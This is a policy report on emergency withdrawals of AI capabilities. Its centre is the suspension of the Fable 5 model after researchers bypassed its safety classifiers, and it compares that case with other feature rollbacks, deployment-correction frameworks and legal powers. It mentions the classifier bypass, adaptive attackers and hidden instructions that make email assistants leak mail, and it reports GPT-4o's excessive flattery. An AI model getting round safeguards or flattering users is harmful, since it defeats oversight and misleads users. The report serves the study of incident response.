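The public evidence about the danger mostly favours Anthropic. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter whom Sy interviewed, said that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report considered the order an overreaction. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. That is Anthropic's summary, though, and its description of the bypass became slightly less reassuring over time. By 30 June it acknowledged that Fable 5 had in one case also written code demonstrating how to exploit a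 vulnerability. The government has not published the evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

The procedure is harder to defend. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that the decision wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The demand also left no time for a repair, since Anthropic's eventual fix took about two weeks. The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. None of this proves that the motive was political, but a published threshold would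 have helped people judge whether the government was applying the same standard to everyone.

### What customers lost

The disruption was smaller than the number of users suggests. Forrester thinks few large companies suffered much, because most had not had time to build Fable 5 into their products. Those that had were hit harder. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), from The State of AI, a small news outlet, reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and GitHub Copilot all lost the model at once. Sessions already running failed, and new requests went to the older Opus 4.8.

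Customers could keep using Anthropic's other models, but switching was not always simple. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the steps in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A company had to find every program that could call either model, including its suppliers' software, and check where those requests now went. The firm also advised companies to record when access stopped and which model took over. A company that had promised clients it would use only models it had tested might not be free to accept Opus 4.8 as a replacement without a review.

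Project Glasswing's partners, who used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses before attackers did, lost access to it for at least two weeks. Dozens of researchers and technology workers complained in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Any assessment of the suspension should weigh its benefits against the vulnerabilities that stayed open longer because of it.

Forrester advises companies to list every process that depends on a specific model and to test a substitute before they need it. It warns against simply moving to a foreign supplier, which would expose them to a different government's decisions. It also notes that the law may bar a supplier from giving any warning, so a contract that promises notice may not help.

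### The new classifier and its false alarms

Anthropic had deliberately made Fable 5's original classifiers cautious, so they also blocked many harmless requests. It calls this a safety margin, which is meant to ensure that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass stayed within this margin and exposed routine defensive work rather than the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual.

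Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The company says the answers to the small share of requests that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% applies to one known technique. As with the email assistants discussed earlier, an attacker who adapts may do much better.

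The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days of the model's return about blocked coding tasks and basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at separating misuse from legitimate work, but until it does, the classifier will restrict some legitimate uses too.

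### Features withdrawn within days of release

Companies have made smaller emergency withdrawals without a government order, including two in July 2026. In one, Meta let Instagram users generate images of people by mentioning their public accounts, then dropped the function three days later after criticism from a Hollywood union and others, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* reports that the function was part of a larger set of AI features.

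Google added an image generator to Google Earth on 30 July and removed it the next day. OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026) records that people had used it to make realistic but false pictures of real places. Google said professionals had found good uses for the tool but some shared images appeared to break its rules, according to Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026).

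The table sets these beside three earlier cases.

| Case | Trigger | Time from launch to withdrawal | What the company cut | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Historically false pictures, such as Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms | 3 weeks | Images of people; other images stayed | After six months, with a new image model, first for paying users |
| Apple's news summaries, 2025 | False headlines, including one attributed to the BBC | 13 weeks in the US | Summaries of news and entertainment alerts; other summaries stayed | After about eight months, as a choice with a warning |
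| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Excessive flattery and agreement | 3 days | The whole update, through a rollback | The update did not return |
| Instagram images from public accounts, 2026 | Privacy complaints | 3 days | Images made by mentioning an account | Meta ended the function |
| Google Earth image generator, 2026 | False satellite images | 1 day | The generator | Google promised stronger safeguards first |

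Google's release notes for Earth list new features on 26 August and 6 October but not the return of the image generator. This suggests the image generator was still unavailable, though release notes can be incomplete.

Most of these companies removed only the part that caused the problem. OpenAI could not do that with GPT-4o, because the flattery was spread through the model's behaviour. It first changed the model's written instructions as a stopgap, then restored the previous version, which took about a day. It could do this because it still had the version people had been using a few days earlier.

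Apple was the slowest, partly because its summaries ran on people's phones. It stopped them through a software update, which reached the public 45 days after the BBC complained. Anyone who did not install the update kept the old behaviour, much as people had kept old versions of Flash.

Companies also tend to underestimate how long a repair will take. A few days after Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, hoped to restore it within a couple of weeks, but it took six months.

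It is easiest to withdraw a product quickly when hardly anyone depends on it yet. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) make this point in *Deployment corrections* with two older cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of offensive messages, and Meta's science model Galactica lasted three days. They worry that companies will hesitate much longer over a model that thousands of other products rely on. The Fable 5 case doesn't show whether they are right, because the model was only three days old and the government made the decision.

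In all five cases in the table, the public could see the problem and share examples of it. When a hidden instruction makes an AI product copy someone's email without their knowledge, there is no visible example to share, so a company that waits for complaints will be slow to withdraw features that cause this kind of harm.

### Acting before the facts are clear

A company that receives a report of a dangerous flaw has to decide whether to withdraw the capability before it knows if the report is right. The decision depends on the chance that the flaw is serious, the harm a serious flaw would cause each day, and the capability's value to the people who would lose it.

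Suppose a serious flaw would cause $50 million of harm a day, and suspending the model would cost users $2 million a day. Restricting the model instead would prevent 80% of the harm and cost users $0.2 million a day. The table gives the expected daily cost of each option.

| Chance that the flaw is serious | Leave the model alone | Restrict it | Suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.05m | $0.21m | $2m |
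| 1% | $0.5m | $0.3m | $2m |
| 15% | $7.5m | $1.7m | $2m |
| 30% | $15m | $3.2m | $2m |

Restriction has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance is between 0.5% and 18%. An official who puts the chance at 15% and a company that puts it at 1% should therefore both choose restriction while they investigate, even though they disagree widely about the report.

If a serious flaw would cause a larger harm, such as $5 billion a day, suspension becomes the best choice once the chance that the flaw is serious passes 0.18%. This is the strongest argument for the government's approach in June, if officials believed that the bypass could give attackers a powerful weapon. The estimate of that chance should also change as evidence comes in. A suspension that was reasonable on the first evening may no longer be justified a week later, after tests have lowered the estimate.

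This calculation assumes that the company has a restriction ready. A company that has to invent one during the emergency can only leave the model alone or switch it off.

### Preparing for a sudden withdrawal

The report *Deployment corrections* sets out a plan for having these choices ready. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, researchers at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapted the plan from the way security teams respond to computer break-ins. It applies only to models that the developer still controls, and it divides the possible measures into five kinds, which a company can combine.

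| Measure | Example | A situation it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain accounts, or keep only an approved list | The company can identify the attackers, or can identify customers it trusts |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | The harm depends on volume, as with mass disinformation |
| Restrict a capability or feature | Filter answers, or stop customers from training the model further | The harm comes from a particular kind of answer |
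| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off the model's tools | The model is unreliable in one setting but safe in others |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model completely | The cause is unknown, or new attacks appear faster than the company can block them |

Anthropic used three of these within three weeks. It shut both models down, brought Mythos 5 back for an approved list of organisations, and then brought Fable 5 back with a new filter.

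The plan has four stages. In the first, preparation, the company decides which events would trigger which measures. For example, if someone used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, staff would call an emergency meeting, keep access for customers whose safety depends on the model, and move everyone else to an older one. The company would also agree on fallbacks with those customers. A hospital might go back to an earlier model, ordinary software or a person.

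The second stage is monitoring. A company can test the model regularly after release, scan its answers and accept reports from outside researchers. If it sets the threshold for alarms too low, staff will start to ignore the alarms or shut the model down for no reason. The plan therefore suggests a low threshold for mild measures, such as a filter, and a high one for a shutdown.

In the third stage, the company first contains the harm, for instance by closing an attacker's account, and then fixes the cause, which may take much longer. In the last stage, recovery, outside testers check the fix before the model returns, and the company works out why it missed the problem.

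Someone also needs the authority to act quickly. O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe an imaginary incident in which a model starts giving strange answers at night. An automatic rule suspends most access once users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team follows a written plan and shuts the model down completely. They compare this with a Toyota assembly line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production.

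Even with such a plan, companies have good reasons to delay a shutdown. A shutdown loses them money and hurts their reputation, and customers may move to a less careful competitor. Contracts that guarantee a level of service can add pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon, so the report recommends an exemption for emergencies.

The ideas have since spread. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes these measures in a wider set of defences and argues that companies will need them because testing before release cannot find every risk. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

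Anthropic adopted several more of the recommendations after the Fable 5 suspension. It promised to notify the government quickly of serious bypasses, set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and invited outside researchers to submit bypasses they had found. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it also began to draft a scale for rating them. The draft has four criteria:

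- **Capability gain:** how much the bypass lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of use:** how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain it.

For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

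A shared scale would have made the June dispute more precise, but it might not have produced agreement. Anthropic would presumably have given the Amazon bypass a low score for capability gain, and the officials who spoke of a cyber weapon would have given it a high one. The scale needs an independent body to assign scores, or at least an agreed way to settle disputes.

### Who may order a withdrawal in the European Union

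The EU's AI Act divides the power to seek a withdrawal by type of product. For general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, the European Commission holds it. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

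For finished AI systems, such as a program that screens job applicants, the power lies mainly with national market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe products. If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, it can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country.

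The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than this report does, to mean stopping a product from reaching new customers. Its term "recall" covers disabling a product for people who already have it, which would include Anthropic's action on 12 June.

These procedures give a company more chance to respond than Anthropic had. The Commission can begin with a structured discussion, and the company can offer commitments. But a discussion takes time, which an emergency may not allow. The Commission could not have used its powers in the Fable 5 case, because they took effect only in August 2026.

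### Who may order a withdrawal in the United States

The United States has no general law that lets the government recall an AI model. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has sometimes made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Ever in 2021. But it did this through a legal settlement, which is too slow for an emergency.

In June the government used export law. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has regularly used such letters to block sales of computer chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It calls the breadth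 of the Anthropic order unprecedented because the order applied to every foreign national in the world.

Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is how an export order could apply to Anthropic's staff in California.

It is doubtful whether the law really extends to people who only use a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main objections:

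- A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as its release.
- The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.
- The rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the compiled form of a program, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code.
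- The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from everywhere.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. If enough access lets a foreign laboratory reproduce much of the model, providing that access begins to resemble transferring the technology. Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some of the answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyberattack tool. He finds the order's legal basis plausible overall but doubts that it covers all remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered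 it.

A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubts made no difference to the suspension. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it within five hours, because ignoring an export order is a serious risk for a company that might later lose in court.

The administration has also used less formal pressure. In an executive order of 2 June, it asked developers to share advanced models with the government before release. Just Security stresses that the arrangement is voluntary and does not create a licensing system, which the president could not lawfully do without authority from Congress. However, *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before general release.

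In August the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework for these reviews but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Without the text, businesses that build on these models cannot tell what would lead to another sudden withdrawal or what a developer would have to do to end it.

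## Removing a capability that rivals and downloadable copies still offer

A government order or a company's own decision to remove a feature usually covers only one company's products. If a competitor still offers the feature, users who lose it can switch to that competitor, and the risk continues there.

Suppose a million people use a feature that causes harm averaging $10 per user a year, and its maker removes it. If 60% of them move to a rival whose version is equally risky, the removal prevents $4 million of the $10 million in harm and costs the maker 600,000 customers. If the rival is less careful and its version causes $20 of harm per user, total harm rises to $12 million. Removal by one company reduces the total only if

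share of users who move × (rival's harm per user ÷ own harm per user) < 1

Even when that condition holds, a company that removes the capability alone bears the whole loss of customers but gets only part of the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for its rivals to go first. If they all remove it together, none of them loses customers to a rival that kept it.

### Apple's refusal of Flash

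Apple acted alone in refusing to support Flash on the iPhone. The iPhone had never run Flash, so its owners lost nothing. Apple moved more gently on the Mac, where people already used Flash. WebKit's *Adobe Announces Flash Distribution and Updates to End* dates the start of the Mac's transition away from Flash to 2010, when Apple stopped installing it on new machines.

Cult of Mac's *Steve Jobs trashes Adobe Flash in devastatingly blunt open letter* reprints the memo in which Jobs defended Apple's refusal to allow Flash on the iPhone. He wrote that Flash was the main cause of crashes on Macs, had a poor security record and drained batteries. He said an iPhone could play video for up to 10 hours if its chip decoded it, but for less than 5 if software did, as most Flash sites then required. Adobe's chief executive disputed the battery claim and blamed the crashes on Apple's software.

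Adobe also accused Apple of protecting its App Store. Jobs denied it, but parts of his memo support the charge. He answered the complaint that iPhones could not play Flash games by pointing to the 50,000 games and entertainment titles in the App Store. He said his most important reason was that if developers wrote iPhone apps with another company's tools, Apple would depend on that company to support new features. That reason had little to do with security. Apple probably wanted both to protect its App Store and to avoid Flash's security problems, which were real.

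Refusing to support Flash did Apple little harm because people bought iPhones for other reasons and most popular video was available in another format. Some rival phones ran Flash, but not well enough to attract many people. In 2011 the technology writer Walt Mossberg told Adobe's chief executive that Flash performed badly on Android.

### The joint announcement of July 2017

On desktop computers, any browser maker that dropped Flash while many sites still needed it would have lost users to competitors.

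Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* announced the end of Flash "in collaboration with" Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. WP Tavern reported that Google, Microsoft and Mozilla published their own plans the same day. The interim steps differed by browser, but every plan ended Flash support by the end of 2020, when Adobe's own support also ended.

A browser that kept Flash after 2020 would have offered its users a plugin that nobody repaired, so most of the advantage of keeping it was gone. Adobe could bring this about because it was the only supplier of Flash Player, but no single company supplies the language models behind competing AI products.

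Google has since made coordination with other browsers part of its normal procedure. Chrome for Developers explains that Chrome does not usually remove a feature if other browsers plan to keep it. Removing XSLT fit this policy because Firefox and Safari also planned to drop it. Switching off NPAPI in 2015 would have broken it, since both browsers still supported NPAPI at the time.

The rule protects users from websites suddenly breaking only in Chrome. But it can keep a risky feature available for as long as one major browser maker wants it, much as advertisers' reluctance kept third-party cookies available.

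### Manifest V2 and the security argument

Google ended Manifest V2, an older system for browser extensions, without waiting for its rivals. Extensions are small programs that users add to a browser, such as password managers and ad blockers. Each has a manifest, a file that lists what it may do. The rule about other browsers concerns features that websites use, so it may not strictly have applied to Manifest V2, but the problem was similar.

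Under Manifest V2, an ad blocker could inspect each request the browser was about to send and cancel it. Under its replacement, Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Extensions must also contain all their own code, instead of fetching some from elsewhere after Google has reviewed them.

Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* shows that Google withdrew V2 extensions in stages. It stopped accepting new public V2 extensions in January 2022, began disabling installed ones for ordinary users in October 2024, and removed the option to turn them back on in July 2025. Some workarounds kept working until Chrome 150, which Google scheduled for 30 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google is about to disable uBlock Origin*. On 31 August, Google removed the remaining V2 extensions from its store.

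The security case is that an extension that can read and alter everything a browser sends is useful to a thief, and some extensions turn malicious after people install them. A Google engineer quoted in *Google Chrome update will close the door on ad blockers* also cited the burden of maintaining the old code and several recent bugs that affected only V2.

In *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024) tested how much protection the new system gave. They collected 517 extensions confirmed as malicious, converted them to V3 with an automatic tool, and ran each one in a browser. They counted an extension as still working if it loaded and tried to contact a known malicious address.

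| Stage | Malicious extensions still working |
|---|---|
| After automatic conversion | 154 (29.8%) |
| After a further change to let them load outside code | 290 (56%) |

The 44% that still failed probably overstates the share of attacks that V3 prevented. The converter could not handle every extension, harmless or malicious, so some probably failed for ordinary technical reasons. A criminal with a working business would also spend longer on the conversion than an automatic tool does.

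The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also questioned V3's security benefit (EFF, 2021). It quoted the manager of Firefox's add-on operations, who said malicious extensions are mostly meant to collect data, which they can do by watching requests without blocking them. This fits Pantelaios and Kapravelos's collection, in which 356 of the 517 malicious extensions gathered data about users. V3 probably made some attacks harder, but the gain looks modest compared with that from removing plugins, which had direct access to the computer.

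### The charge of self-interest

Google owns the leading browser and one of the largest advertising networks, and ad blockers were among the extensions Manifest V3 affected most. EFF called this an inherent conflict of interest and argued that Google could have reviewed extensions more thoroughly instead of limiting all of them.

Early tests found little sign that Google had weakened ad blockers, whether or not it wanted to. *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, compared the V2 and V3 versions of four popular ad blockers. It used a main sample of 114 websites, measured in ten rounds, and two further samples. It found no statistically significant loss in blocking adverts or trackers, and one of the four, Stands, blocked about six more trackers in its V3 version. The V3 versions made pages look slightly worse, because they more often left empty boxes where adverts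 had been.

This result is partly due to the critics. Google raised the limits on rules after ad blocker makers complained, and Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024) lists the new limits as 330,000 fixed rules and 30,000 that an extension can add later. The makers also spent years building workarounds. The study measured how well the blockers handled the adverts of the time, so it can't show how quickly they would adapt if advertisers changed their methods. Many developers had feared losing that ability to adapt.

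The security gain and the harm to ad blockers both seem smaller than the two sides claimed. Google's motives remain hard to judge from outside, because worry about malicious extensions or about advertising revenue could have led to much the same change. A company in this position could make its security claim easier to believe by publishing the number of attacks it expects to prevent and letting outsiders check it afterwards.

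Other browser makers have taken different positions on V2. The table combines those positions, as described in August in *Firefox will continue to support uBlock Origin, says Mozilla* (Brinkmann, 2026), with the account of a critical blogger, ppb1701, in *The Door Is Shut. Finally, Completely*.

| Browser | Position on V2 extensions in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Firefox | Keeps V2 alongside V3 |
| Brave | Keeps support for four named extensions, including the ad blocker uBlock Origin |
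| Opera | Promises support in public, but has reportedly asked developers to move to V3 |
| Edge | Began disabling V2 extensions in February |

Brave, Opera and Edge all use Chromium, the open-source code that Google largely develops. Their developers can keep V2, but they have to maintain it themselves once Google deletes it from Chromium. A dominant supplier can therefore achieve nearly the same result as a joint removal without an agreement. EFF predicted this, and also predicted that few people would switch browsers over a dispute about extensions.

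The evidence on whether people left Chrome conflicts. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, recorded almost no change in Chrome's share of desktop traffic, from 67.71% in the third quarter of 2025 to 67.88% a year later, according to *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026). Firefox, the obvious alternative for users of V2 extensions, fell from 8.04% to 7.40%. StatCounter, which counts page views on sites that carry its tracking code, instead shows Chrome losing share and Firefox gaining it. Neowin's *Google Chrome continues crushing other browsers, reaches new all-time high* (2025) put Chrome at 71.86% of desktop use and Firefox below 5%, but by September 2026 StatCounter had Chrome at 65.09% and Firefox at 6.11%, according to *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026).

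The Cloudflare comparison also starts too late to capture anyone who left at once, because Chrome had disabled V2 extensions for most people before or during the first of those quarters. Those users would already be missing from the baseline. If ad blockers stop StatCounter's code from running, its figures undercount the people most likely to care about the change. Neither source supports a confident claim that users left or stayed.

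*Agentic AI* (2026) observes that users who do care must now switch browsers to escape the restriction. Firefox gives them that option, so whatever risk V2 carries continues outside Chrome. Mozilla accepts that risk deliberately and says it supports both systems because people should be able to shape their own experience online.

### Weaker models and the Fable 5 bypass

AI companies often argue that withdrawing a model achieves little if other models can do the same thing. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5, which it suspended in June 2026 under a US government order after Amazon's researchers bypassed its safeguards.

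Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one attack that Fable 5 had demonstrated.

Kimi K2.7 matters most here because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the model's weights. The US government could order Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, and could have pressured OpenAI too, but nobody can switch off the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers had obtained lost nothing when Fable 5 was switched off.

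Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it was trying to show that the order had been unnecessary, and it chose and ran the tests itself. Its announcement doesn't say how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance each received. Both make a large difference in security work. For example, finding a flaw somewhere in a large program is much harder than recognising it after someone has pointed to the right file. The comparison also covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. If officials feared that the same technique would expose more serious abilities, they would not have been reassured to learn that Kimi could match the first few results. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities.

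This argument could also justify never removing a dangerous ability. If four companies offer it, each can point to the other three, and the ability may stay available because no company would make a difference by removing it alone. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses has the same problem, because it measures capability gain against existing tools, including weaker models. A bypass would therefore score lower each time a rival released a better model, even though the harm it could do had not changed.

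That is still the right calculation when a company or an official has to decide what one suspension would achieve in a single emergency, but it is a poor guide to what the whole industry should offer.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that generates images from written descriptions, and anyone can download it. Early versions could produce sexual images, including fake ones of real people and of children, and the company withdrew this ability in a later version.

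Stability AI filtered sexually explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It discarded any picture that an automated classifier gave more than a 0.1 probability of being explicit. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive at the time, argued that an open model should not be able to draw both children and sexual content, because users could combine the two.

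The filter was so strict that it also threw out many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew bodies badly. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1. Its last stage of training used a threshold of 0.98, which excluded only the pictures that the classifier was almost certain about.

Users who disliked the change could keep using version 1.5 instead of waiting for 2.1, and many did. Version 1.5 had come out a month before 2.0 and still worked on their own computers. Other people trained it further and shared the results, so the older model kept improving after its makers had moved on to 2.0.

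Later attempts to withdraw version 1.5 itself achieved little more. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the model's training data had included links to images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards. In August 2024 Runway, the company that had published version 1.5, deleted it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but another account put a copy on the same site.

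In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 downloadable models that people had adapted from Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer open model, to imitate particular individuals. About 96% of them imitated women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0. One person may account for many downloads, and not every image made with these models is sexual, but the figures leave little doubt that the ability remained available after its removal from the official model.

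The removal may still have had some value. Someone who downloaded the newest official version got a model worse at making sexual images, and people who lack skill or determination often use whatever they find first. Websites can also refuse to host a harmful model, which makes it harder to find. The larger lesson is that filtering the first version would have done far more than filtering the fifth or sixth.

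### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI could act more firmly than Stability AI because its chatbots run on its own servers. Several families had sued the company, alleging that its chatbots, which play invented characters, had harmed their children. One of the children, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, had killed himself.

In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lowered the limit. It offered them other features instead, including Stories, in which the user steers a plot by choosing between options. This was a restriction by the definitions used here, because adults kept the full product. The restriction depended on the company's ability to tell who was a minor.

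Character.AI said at the time that fewer than 10% of its about 20 million monthly users gave an age under 18. The ban could therefore have affected up to 2 million people, plus any minors who had claimed to be adults but failed the new age checks.

There seem to be no public data on what these users did after the ban. They could have stopped using companion chatbots, switched to Stories, lied about their age or moved to another app, and the value of the ban depends heavily on how many did each. Figures from Character.AI on how many accounts closed would not show this, because they would count users who quit companion chatbots together with those who moved to another app.

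Many of the teenagers who lost Character.AI probably already had another chatbot, so switching would have been easy. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers in the autumn of 2025, just before the ban, only 9% had used Character.AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT and 23% for Google's Gemini.

Moving to ChatGPT may or may not have made them safer. A general assistant may encourage less role-play and have better safeguards for someone in distress, while a small companion app with no age checks might do neither. In the formula at the start of this section, moving to a general assistant could make the harm per user much smaller, and moving to a small companion app could make it larger. A survey that recorded only how many users left would miss this difference. The company could have asked a sample of young users, with their parents' consent, what they were using three and six months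 later.

### The European ban on nudification apps

A law can solve part of this problem by applying to every supplier at once. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude or sexual images. It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The EU added the ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July.

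Before the ban, a company that refused to offer this function could lose customers to one that did, as the formula describes. Now no company can legally offer it in the EU. The AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell there, so a company can't lawfully serve European customers by moving abroad. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines this large should deter a large company far more than an anonymous website that can close and reopen under another name.

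Downloadable models are harder to regulate. The AI Act exempts much open-source software but not systems it prohibits, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by releasing a nudification tool as open source. However, the Act's duties for people who use AI do not apply to private individuals in their personal lives. It therefore does little about someone who runs an old copy of Stable Diffusion at home, though that person may be breaking other laws, such as those against abusive images.

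A complete ban is easy to justify for an app that advertises fake nudes, because it has no innocent purpose to protect. A general image editor that can also remove clothes is harder to deal with because it has many innocent uses. Its maker needs an effective way to restrict that capability, as the controversy over the chatbot Grok showed earlier this year. The ban began only days ago, so there is no useful evidence yet on how many services have closed or where their customers have gone.

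### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that competing AI companies agree to limit how capable their models become. The limits would mostly affect abilities that nobody has released, so they would not count as a withdrawal here. But a company that stops first risks losing ground to one that continues, just as a company that withdraws a capability does. OpenAI's leaders wrote that pausing the training and evaluation of their strongest models in September had come at "a real competitive cost".

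OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki began the campaign with an essay on 22 November. On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits that could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit.

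Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that narrows the next token down to two equally likely choices has a perplexity of 2, and a lower number means better predictions. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

loss = ln(perplexity)

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes a proposal under which companies would not cross a first limit on model loss until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. OpenAI measured loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

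Perplexity is attractive because companies already measure it and it changes fairly smoothly as models improve. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his company's figures and two objections.

Losses from different companies aren't directly comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code and some code is easier to predict. A loss of 0.8 at Anthropic could represent a stronger or weaker model than a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI. A shared set of test code would fix this, but the companies would have to keep it secret from everyone who trains models, including their own staff.

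Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful results and can make it much more capable without improving its perplexity. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal index of capability put them at 127 and 142.5. A limit based on perplexity would have applied equally to both. Kaplan also warned that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The displacement would then happen within a single company, to a stage of training that the agreement did not measure.

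The biggest difference from the end of Flash is that compliance is harder for outsiders to verify. In 2021, anyone could open a page in Chrome, Firefox or Edge and see whether Flash still ran. Nobody outside OpenAI can run its test, and a company that broke the agreement might not release the model that would prove the breach. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays named an outside body to check compliance, while Kaplan's post raised the possibility of placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

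An agreement would also have to include the companies that are slightly behind. A limit stops the leaders first, and everyone else can keep training until they reach it. If the nearest company outside the agreement were six months behind, the companies inside it would gain roughly six months to improve their safeguards before they had to choose between the limit and their lead. If the outside company also published its weights, no later agreement could withdraw the model.

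## Checking whether the risk fell or moved

It is easier for a company to show that a capability has gone than to show that anyone is safer. Attackers may have switched to another method, or the harm may already have been falling for some other reason. To find out, the company has to do four things, and it should plan them before the withdrawal:

1. Choose the harm to measure, so that nobody can pick a more flattering measure afterwards.
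2. Find a comparison group, ideally similar people who keep the capability for a while.
3. Count the same harm when it arrives by other routes.
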